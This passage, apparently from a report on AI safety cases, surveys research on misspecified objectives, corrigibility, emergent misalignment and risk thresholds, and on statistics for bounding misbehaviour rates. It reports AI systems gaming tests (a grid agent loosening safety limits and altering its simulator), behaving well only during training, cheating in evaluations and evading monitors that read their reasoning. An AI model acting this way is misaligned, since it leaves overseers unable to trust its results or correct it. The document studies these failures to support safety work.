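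They then ask how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold. Their answer has the form

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p} \times D$$

where $I$ is the information in bits. $D$ depends on how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. $p$ is the chance that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could actually bring it about, taken for the most achievable outcome. When $p$ is small, the objective has to cover a great many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unreachable.

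One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. A less competent agent would struggle to get even one change accepted. Designers can forbid this trick once they have seen it, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid in advance.

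Marklund and colleagues also prove that even an objective with very little information can lead to better results than having no AI, if the designers limit the agent's capability by the right amount. They call this Goldilocks' Law. A flawed objective that is useful in a weak agent can therefore be catastrophic in a strong one.

The size of the danger, however, depends on rough guesses. Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and an objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. If $D$ were 40 bits and $p$ one in a million, the objective would need only about five megabytes, and developers already collect more human feedback than that. The main theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about one outcome from what it learns about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption only for groups of similar outcomes,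 but language models do generalise from the examples people give them.

The effect of more optimisation also depends on how the errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language models that learn from a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. The paper treats each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, centred on zero. Then an answer's expected quality is half its score, so an answer that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. Selecting answers with higher and higher scores therefore keeps raising their average quality.

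The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Financial returns are a familiar example. A very high score then almost always comes from one enormous error. As the score required to accept an answer rises, the expected quality of accepted answers falls back to that of an answer picked at random.

Developers usually try to limit this sort of problem by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward, with almost no penalty, by occasionally giving an answer with a huge error.

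"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, because the theorem implies that optimisation may achieve nothing, not that it makes things worse. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings that a language model wrote. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is fairly good news. But the proof that more optimisation helps in the light-tailed case assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. For example, if the reward model misjudges only mediocre answers, the highest scores go to mediocre answers even with light tails.

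These theorems show that safety can drop abruptly and that greater capability can cause the drop, but not where it would occur in any real model. They also leave open whether real models pursue a fixed goal as single-mindedly as the agents in the proofs.

### Can a nearly aligned system help to fix itself?

Christiano's influential *Corrigibility* (2017) argues that there is plenty of room for error in aligning an AI. An AI is corrigible if it helps people notice and correct their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents with slightly wrong preferences would pass those preferences on to any AI they built, so the error would persist or grow. A corrigible agent would instead want its successors to share its overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve.

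Christiano compares a nearly aligned system to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble to either side leads back to the middle. He calls the set of acceptable starting points a "broad basin of attraction". To be in the basin, an AI mainly needs to predict that people want it to turn off when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. It doesn't need a precise theory of human values.

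If Christiano is right that there is a basin of attraction around corrigibility, alignment could be graded while the property that matters for safety is close to binary, because a system inside the basin improves and one outside it may not. He writes that the basin would let people treat failures as separate events and stop worrying about slight imperfections. A safety case could then aim to show that a system is corrigible, which is much easier than showing that its values are perfect.

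The argument depends on why the system accepts correction. Christiano warns that if an agent is corrigible only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values would make them adversaries. He also grants that some small changes to a mind would move it out of the basin of attraction, and that corrigibility learned in training could fail in unfamiliar situations.

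Jeremy Gillen's reply, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, is about those unfamiliar situations. He compares the problem to building a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders fix the leaks, and soon the ship passes every test. But the customer needs it to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and the builders can't test that on the lake. Most of their work is understanding how the ocean differs from the lake.

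Gillen argues that some faults in an AI would appear only after it has helped to run several large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own situation. Similarly, a person may not discover an ambition until it becomes achievable, or may stop trying to please their teachers after examining why they do it. Even an honest AI couldn't report such faults in advance, because it wouldn't know about them. Developers who train away each visible problem may also remove the symptoms without fixing the cause.

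Gillen accepts that better tools would improve the odds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly and considers failure "near guaranteed". The ship analogy is a good reason not to rely on passing tests alone, but a weaker reason to think failure is nearly certain. His estimate comes from imagining faults that would pass every test, and he acknowledges that this method may overcount them. Real shipbuilders also learn from the ships they lose. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on how much damage a failed system can do.

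### Power and the room for error

People are misaligned with one another too. They disagree about religion, money and what makes a good life, yet they mostly trade, share roads and obey the same courts. If any small difference in values led to disaster, cities probably could not function.

The usual reply is that people cooperate partly because they have to. A shopkeeper who wants your money has to offer you something for it, because taking it would bring the police. Rulers with fewer limits on their power have often treated people much worse. Human cooperation is therefore good evidence that misalignment is tolerable between parties of roughly equal power, but much weaker evidence that it is tolerable in a system that could get what it wanted without anyone's help. It still suggests that limits on a system's power can make up for some flaws in its goals.

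In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sets a lower standard than a perfect match with human values. He asks for access to the main benefits of superintelligence and for safety, which means avoiding a "loss of control" in which AIs that nobody intended to seek power end up dominating the planet. People solve the problem if they achieve both while building superintelligent agents whose abilities they can use safely. They don't need agents with perfect motives, or a guarantee that later, more powerful systems will be safe. Part of the benefit would be the agents' help with making those later systems safe.

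Loss of control is still a threshold, but many imperfect systems would not cross it. An agent that flatters its users or cuts corners might never try to escape or resist shutdown. A safety case that uses Carlsmith's standard could accept such faults and focus on ruling out power-seeking.

The standard becomes harder to meet as people give AI more work. Carlsmith notes that an AI can sabotage a laboratory's computer security more easily if it already does most of the security work. A tendency that was harmless in a chatbot may be dangerous in the same model once it has that job, even though its goals have not changed. He also acknowledges that one developer could solve the problem, in his sense, too late to stop somebody else's system.

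Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers behind the heavy-tails result, has since become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, since progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more worried about the point at which AI systems become more powerful than people and can do many more things, including hiding what they do. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, described current alignment work as "easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman.

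These three differ mostly on whether people will be able to recover from the next serious failure. They don't seem to disagree much about how well today's models behave. Testing a model's alignment can't by itself show whether people will be able to recover, because that also depends on the model's abilities and on what people let it control.

### When narrow bad training spreads

Experiments on trained models can test whether a fault that looks small and local is a sign of a broader problem. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

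Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired each question with a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. They trained GPT-4o on one type of answer in one field, then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on good advice didn't do this. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to spot in training data.

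One explanation is that it may be easier for a model to learn to give bad advice in general than to give bad advice only about cars. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes findings that a broadly misaligned solution is more stable, and fits the training data better, than one confined to the narrow task. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

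Even when misalignment spread beyond the training topic, it affected only a minority of answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models on 168 prompts outside their training topic, with eight answers to each. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the model trained on financial advice and 27.3% for the one trained on sports.

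Both the amount of bad data and its content affect misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment depended on the share of wrong answers in the training data. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the bad examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced 20%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the data, for example from requests for advice to coding tasks, greatly reduced the rate. A developer therefore can't conclude that a dataset is safe just because very little of it is bad.

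It is less clear whether the change is sudden. Some early work reported that a model flipped sharply from aligned to misaligned during training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this transition by training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular points during training, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Misbehaviour rose steeply soon after training on risky advice began, but the abrupt internal changes reported in earlier work didn't consistently match the changes in behaviour.

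In Rao and colleagues' experiment, just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to make the model safe again, and a second round of bad advice seemed to have no effect. They then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that the flaw was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues had generated, not in the data of earlier studies. On this reading, matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity to bad training, but the original effect still stands.

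Other results look more gradual. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that in most cases misalignment increases steadily, along a logarithmic curve, as the model fits the bad data more closely. *Emergent Misalignment* tracks a smaller model at every saved stage of training on medical data and finds that made-up facts increase early, while malicious behaviour appears only later. Wang and colleagues also saw misalignment grow during reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer.

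Using a cutoff score to define misalignment can make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues count a coherent answer as misaligned if another model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. If the scores of a model's answers fell from about 35 to about 25, the measured rate of misalignment could rise from almost 0% to almost 100%.

On balance, the evidence that alignment has a universal tipping point during training is weak. But even if a model loses its alignment gradually, it could cause no serious harm until it is misaligned enough, or powerful enough, to do something irreversible.

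The spread matters more for a safety case than the speed. If a model has learned to write insecure code, its developer shouldn't assume that the problem is limited to code. Wang and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. These faults are narrower than suggesting bank robbery, but they are more worrying for anyone who relies on oversight to catch other faults.

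### Well aligned so far

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods for weaknesses. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is seriously worried about later ones. He would find it a close call to choose between the values of an average person and those that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would hold after ideal reflection, but he would probably pick the model's.

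He is worried because developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. When he wrote, in November 2025, people could still read a record of what a model had done and tell whether it was acceptable, and models that misbehaved tended to write out their bad reasoning openly. Neither is guaranteed for systems smarter than their overseers.

In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance that each of several causes of misalignment would be catastrophic. He gave 5–10% to the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, and has since lowered this to 1–5%. He gave 10–15% to later training that accidentally favours a misaligned character. He gave the highest estimate, 20–25%, to extensive training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence, and he still considers it the most worrying cause.

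His account of the last case includes a possible sudden drop in alignment. At first, training pulls a flawed model back towards what its developers want. But a model with long-term goals of its own has a reason to behave well during training, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to change those goals. Once it behaves well for that reason, it still gets excellent scores, so training no longer corrects its goals and they can drift arbitrarily far.

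A comment on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* disputes the claim that there is little evidence about the hard part. The commenter argues that today's systems show that intelligence needn't look like ruthless optimisation, and that reinforcement learning selects only weakly for the traits Hubinger fears. Because models start out mostly benign, the commenter argues, changing them would take a great deal of such training. This argument is reasonable for training as of 2025, but less so for later models if companies train them for much longer on exactly the tasks Hubinger describes.

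## Setting the level of risk that will be accepted

A developer who can't show that a model is perfectly aligned has to decide how much risk to accept. It is better to decide before testing, because people who have spent a year building a model can usually justify whatever risk they find. Older industries have set such limits for decades, though mostly for hazards that threaten one factory or one aeroplane at a time.

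### Limits on the risk of death

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the British regulator HSE, divides risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk is ruled out whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A broadly acceptable risk is one that most people would ignore in daily life. Tolerable risks fall between the two. People put up with them for the sake of something like a job or a power supply, on the understanding that the risks are properly assessed, reviewed from time to time and kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

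HSE suggests one in a million a year as the top of the broadly acceptable region for an individual's risk of death. It puts the top of the tolerable region at one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk for the benefit of society. These figures are guidelines, and most industries stay far below the upper limits. In construction, for example, about one worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000.

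A limit on each person's risk does little to control the risk of disasters that kill many people at once, so HSE has a separate criterion for them. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of the installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Ministers judged the risk from these installations to be just tolerable after improvements, so the figure is based on what a government once accepted rather than on a theory of what people ought to accept.

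An operator who meets the limits still has to apply ALARP. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered sites holding large amounts of dangerous substances, reduces the rule to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why hasn't the operator done it? High cost is a good answer to the second question only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

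Suppose a new valve would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over the life of a plant. At the 2008 figure of £1.65 million for each death avoided, the valve's safety benefit is worth £330,000. The guidance mentions a suggestion that operators close to the intolerable limit should pay up to ten times the benefit, which would be £3.3 million here. An operator with a much safer plant could decline to buy the valve at a lower price.

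Under ALARP, an AI developer that had met a risk limit would still have to fix problems that are easy to fix. If an hour's work would halve a model's misbehaviour rate, the developer should do it even if the rate is already within the limit. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says its ALARP guidance is for unusual work without established good practice, or for work with a risk of disaster. Building the most capable AI models seems to fit both descriptions.

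### Targets for machines

The international standard IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels to specify how reliable a particular shut-down system has to be, which limits on deaths don't do. Bell, an HSE engineer who chaired an international working group on the subject, explains the method using a 1993 draft of the standard. Engineers estimate the risk from the equipment without any protection, and the protective systems then have to reduce that risk to the target. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the band for each level.

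| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Suppose a chemical vessel overheats once every five years and would explode each time without protection. If the owner accepts one explosion in 10,000 years, the shut-down system can fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in level 3. The permission check in the build-cache example blocked 95% of wrongful deletions, so it failed one time in 20 and would reach level 1 at best.

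A system must do more than meet the number to earn the level. Parts wear out at random, and engineers can estimate how often. Bell distinguishes these failures from systematic faults, such as a mistake in the specification, which appear whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs. Installing a second copy of the system doesn't help, because both copies contain the same mistake. The standard therefore also recommends ways of designing and checking systems, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. Misalignment is more like a mistake in the specification than a worn-out part, since every copy of a model has the same weights.

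Aviation has a much stricter target. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, permits more severe failures less often. A failure that causes passengers some discomfort may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aeroplane, should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

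The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left one in ten million for all the systems. They then assumed there were at most 100 ways for those systems to cause a catastrophe and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion. The figure rests on two rough guesses, but the FAA has kept it because aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe.

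The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a good calculation counts for little if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The figures also apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the regulator accepts disciplined checks of its requirements and design, which must be more rigorous the worse a malfunction would be. An AI developer who adopts the one-in-a-billion figure without these other requirements would be adopting only the easy part of the FAA's approach.

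These industries all grade risk and then make a yes-or-no decision. The FAA draws a line on a chart between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" risk. A shutdown system either reaches the required integrity level or doesn't. So a binary release decision is no reason to think that alignment is binary.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how AI companies could set similar limits. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. For instance, a company might require that a system raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by no more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a model ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, that would require extra safety measures.

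When Koessler and colleagues wrote, several companies had capability thresholds but none appeared to have a clear risk threshold. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but it is hard to know whether a capability threshold is set at the right level without asking how much risk it allows.

They recommend using both. A company would first state how much risk it accepts, then trace the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm. This would show roughly which abilities would push the risk over the limit, and the company could then test for them. American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way to work out which safety measures are adequate.

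A risk threshold makes it harder for a company to justify accepting a risk after the fact. It also helps the company spend its safety budget consistently, and doesn't tie anyone to a particular safeguard that may soon be out of date. The main argument against a threshold is that estimates of AI risk are "still highly unreliable". A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and somebody has to decide how much harm is worth accepting for how much benefit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide this. Until estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

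Relying on capability thresholds works less well for misalignment than for misuse. A capability threshold shows when a model could do serious harm, but not how likely it is to try. Suppose two models have the same abilities, but one misbehaves in one episode in 100 and the other in one in a million. Both are on the same side of every capability threshold. This may not matter much as long as neither could cause a catastrophe. Once both could, the developer needs to know how much misbehaviour is tolerable, which requires a limit on risk.

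### Added risk and total risk

The cybercrime threshold limits marginal risk, the increase in risk compared with a world without the system. A limit on absolute risk covers the total chance of the harm. The two are almost the same for a chemical plant, because there would be no leak without the plant. They differ when other people could cause the harm anyway. Criminals broke into computers long before AI could help them, so it would make little sense to attribute all cybercrime to a new model.

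Small increases in risk can add up under a marginal limit, though. Suppose the chance of some catastrophe is 1% a year, and each new model is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points. After 20 models, the chance could be 3% a year without anyone having broken the rule. The problem is worse if each company compares its model with a world in which its rivals have released similar ones. Every company can then say that its own model adds almost nothing, but its rivals' releases hardly justify its own.

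Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable measure for misuse, where there is a human baseline, but a poor one for misalignment. If a model sabotages its developer's work on its own initiative, the only baseline is what other companies' models might have done, so an absolute limit makes more sense. A limit for society as a whole would still have to be divided among developers, as the Concorde regulators divided theirs among possible failures, and a single company can't do that.

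### What European law requires

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Koessler and colleagues quote its requirement that both the "residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". Covering both is important because small risks can add up. If a system had 50 independent hazards, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm in a year, each might look acceptable, but the chance of at least one harm would be nearly 5%.

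The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable general models. Companies that sign it define measurable tiers of risk in advance, mainly by capabilities, although they can add estimates of risk or of a model's tendency to misbehave. They also leave a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

Neither document gives a figure like one in 10,000 a year. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act requires a judgement about whether risk is acceptable without fully settling the principles for making it. A company could satisfy the wording with a strict limit or a lax one, as long as it can defend its choice.

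### When misalignment is acceptable

van Lier and colleagues try to supply the missing principles. They argue that full alignment is impossible, both in theory and in practice. Whoever chooses a system's values won't represent everyone. A short list of values leaves too much open to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. Values also change, and it may be impossible to teach a machine all the exceptions and background assumptions that people rely on.

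These are good reasons to doubt that any system could match everybody's values exactly, but, like LaCroix's argument, they are much weaker against the narrow claims in a safety case.

van Lier and colleagues also argue that getting as close as possible to full alignment isn't enough, because a very closely aligned system might still learn to do something unacceptable. This would be true even if full alignment were possible. A developer who has tried every known method still has to ask whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and the answer might be no.

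They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builders do, so the builders keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. In the same way, misalignment is acceptable only if the residual risk is limited, justified and open to revision:

- The risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm, taking into account how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether anyone can repair the damage.
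- It is justified if those who impose it can defend it publicly, including who bears it and who had the power to accept it. People may go along with a technology only because they lack information or alternatives, and that doesn't make its risks ethically acceptable.
- It is open to revision if people can reassess it when conditions change. Playground equipment that was once safe now burns children in hotter summers.

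They propose introducing robots in stages, as a kind of social experiment. Developers would first test a robot, and a group of experts would decide which settings suit it. An organisation such as a museum or a hospital would then try it under several overseers. People could take it home only after that trial. At each stage, people could change the plan or stop.

*Acceptable Misalignment* is about robots that keep learning, and it leaves systems based on language models to future work. Much of it applies easily to those systems when the harm is repairable. For example, the agent that clears the build cache could work for one team first, with backups to limit the damage. The other teams could agree to the risk before the agent touched their files, and the company could withdraw the agent if deletions became more common.

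Irreversible harm is harder to deal with, because a decision can be revised only while someone is still able to revise it. A social experiment relies on people surviving errors and learning from them, and on behaviour at one stage being a reasonable guide to behaviour at the next. A model that behaves well because it detects that it is being evaluated would pass every stage until the last. Van Lier and colleagues also compare robots to animals, which are unpredictable within limits that people understand fairly well. People know roughly what a dog can do, but they don't have that knowledge of a new model.

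van Lier and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and say that a low probability doesn't make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out any system with even a tiny chance of causing such harm. If it isn't meant literally, somebody has to say how low a probability is low enough. There is a similar tension in the British approach. HSE says that society rejects some risks because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", but it still gives a tolerable frequency for accidents that kill 50 people.

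### A budget for catastrophe

Suppose a company decides to accept a one in 10,000 chance a year that its model causes a catastrophe, and the model runs a billion episodes a year. Dividing the first figure by the second allows a chance of $10^{-13}$ per episode. No company could test for anything so rare, but it may not have to, because most misaligned acts don't end in catastrophe. The permitted rate of serious misaligned acts is

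$$q = \frac{T}{N \times c}$$

where $T$ is the accepted yearly risk, $N$ is exposure and $c$ is the chance that one serious act leads to a catastrophe. If $c$ is one in a million, $q$ is $10^{-7}$ per episode, or 100 serious acts a year. Even that would take tens of millions of test episodes to confirm. The table shows what happens if $c$ is different.

| Chance that a serious act ends in catastrophe | Serious acts allowed per episode | Serious acts allowed per year |
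|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10^{-11}$ | 0.01 (one a century) |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1 |
| 1 in a million | $10^{-7}$ | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | $10^{-5}$ | 10,000 |

The company chooses $T$ and can count $N$, but it has to guess $c$, because there haven't been enough AI catastrophes to measure it. Two sensible people could easily disagree about $c$ by a factor of 10,000. One would then tolerate 100 serious acts a year, while the other would shut the model down after the first.

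A company could try to estimate $c$ by breaking a catastrophe into steps. To cause one through a serious act, a model might have to get past the monitoring, then gain access to something dangerous, then go unnoticed until it is too late. If each step has a one in 100 chance of success, and the steps are independent, $c$ is one in a million. But a model clever enough to fool the monitoring is probably better than average at the other steps too. If it has a one in two chance at each of the remaining steps once it is past the monitoring, $c$ rises to one in 400. The budget then allows one serious act every 25 years instead of 100 a year.

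The value of $c$ also depends on the model's abilities, access and safeguards, and on the definition of "serious". If a company starts counting rude emails as serious acts, a much smaller share of serious acts could end in catastrophe. Its budget will then allow more serious acts, although the model is no safer.

What $T$ means also depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The HSE guidance on chemical sites extends its 50-death criterion to larger accidents by assuming that an accident twice as deadly should be half as frequent. On that rule, the limit is one in 10,000 a year for an accident that kills 100 people and one in 100 million a year for one that kills a million. If a company uses "catastrophe" to mean a million deaths, its cautious-looking target of one in 10,000 a year is 10,000 times looser than the limit for a chemical plant. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly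 only to major industrial installations, so this is a comparison and not a standard for AI.

The formula assumes a leaky system, in which each episode carries its own small risk. It doesn't work for a doubtful system, which is either misaligned throughout or not at all. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is secretly misaligned throughout, and that such a model would have a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. That alone uses up the budget of one in 10,000, even if the model never commits a serious act in testing. A developer should therefore set aside part of the budget for this risk before working out how many scattered failures to allow.

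### Should companies publish a number?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticise AI companies for not doing this kind of calculation. They wrote the piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but don't claim to speak for all of it. They reviewed safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. In their view, none gave a figure for the residual risk the company would accept, or described a process for estimating residual risk.

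In the frameworks, the companies mostly list dangers they can foresee and explain how they will handle each one. Collman and colleagues object that this leaves out unforeseen dangers and the chance that a test misses a foreseen one. For example, Google DeepMind described measures for models that "pose risks of severe harm". Collman and colleagues say it should have written models that "we assess to" pose such risks, because a dangerous model that passes the tests would get no extra measures. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because researchers didn't yet understand it well enough, but Collman and colleagues see poor understanding as a reason to expect more risk.

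They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, how reliable it thinks its safeguards are, and the most risk it would accept. Even a guess, such as "a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes" from causes nobody has anticipated, would be useful, because people should act very differently if the chance of disaster is 20% than if it is 0.2%. They suspect that companies avoid publishing figures because honest figures would make the companies look reckless.

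The best reply is probably Koessler and colleagues' point that risk estimates are unreliable. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 may give false comfort, and a company under commercial pressure can always choose the low end of the range. Mature industries don't rely on numbers alone. HSE expects operators to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates show, and the FAA wants evidence about the design as well as a calculation.

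This is a good argument against basing the decision on a number alone, but a much weaker one against publishing the number. Koessler and colleagues themselves want companies to define risk thresholds and to use them when setting capability thresholds. Chemical plants and airlines can also fall back on decades of good practice when their estimates are poor, while AI developers have little of it. A published estimate of $c$ might well be wrong, but outsiders could at least see which step in the reasoning they disagreed with, which they can't do when a company says only that its risk is low.

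## Estimating how often a system misbehaves

A company whose risk budget allows 100 serious misaligned acts in a billion episodes has to show that its model's real rate is no higher than $10^{-7}$. It can't observe those episodes in advance, so it runs a sample and uses the results to work out how high the rate could be.

### Defining the count

Before sampling, the company has to write down what counts as misbehaviour, what counts as one episode, and which kinds of episode the rate covers. For the build-cache agent, misbehaviour could be any attempt to delete a file that another team still needs, whether or not the permission check blocks it. An episode could be one clean-up job, and the rate could cover the jobs that the company's teams actually request. A tester would then draw a few thousand jobs at random from last month's requests, run the agent on copies of them, and count the jobs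 with at least one such attempt.

The unit in which a rate of misbehavior is measured matters as much for actions as for forward passes. In one incident Anthropic investigated in 2026, a single run contained nearly 1,900 actions. A developer who multiplied a rate per action by the number of runs could therefore underestimate the harm more than a thousandfold.

The count also depends on how well the tester can detect misbehavior. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read the records of its cybersecurity tests and flag cheating, which it defines as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the models was not an adequate substitute, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written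 reasoning often didn't mention it. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its own figures show what its tool detected, not how any model behaves in absolute terms.

If a monitor catches half of all cases, the true rate is about twice the measured one. This correction is misleading if the monitor tends to miss the worst cases. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had concluded in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted that conclusion.

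### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs $n$ episodes and sees no misbehaviour. If the episodes are independent and typical of real use, and the true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. The tester wants the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, and the usual cutoff is a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

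Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean episodes the upper bound is 1%, and after 30,000 it is one in 10,000. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this length would come out clean less than 5% of the time. That isn't the same as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the test.

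Finding no cases in a small sample does not rule out a substantial rate. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for independent verification of their main claim and found none. The upper limit on the share of papers with such verification was still 27.8%. The rule of three, a slightly different formula, gives 30%.

For a bound of $10^{-7}$, the company needs $3/10^{-7}$, or 30 million, clean episodes. If one episode goes wrong, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$ and the company needs 47 million episodes. It might be able to afford that many short chats, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and 30 million ten-hour runs add up to about 34,000 years of agent time. Running many agents at once would save time, but the company would still have to pay for every run.

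### Where testing runs out

Engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that must fail less than once in a billion hours, the aviation target for catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

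They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If the versions fail independently, you can multiply their failure rates to get a very low combined rate. But separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and showing that they fail independently would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

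In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini approached the limit from another direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate, so that every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After $n$ clean episodes, the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

which is about one half when $m = n$. So 10,000 clean tests justify only an even bet on 10,000 clean episodes in use, and about a 1% chance of a million. Someone with good reasons to expect a low rate can do better, but those reasons then carry most of the argument, and somebody has to check them.

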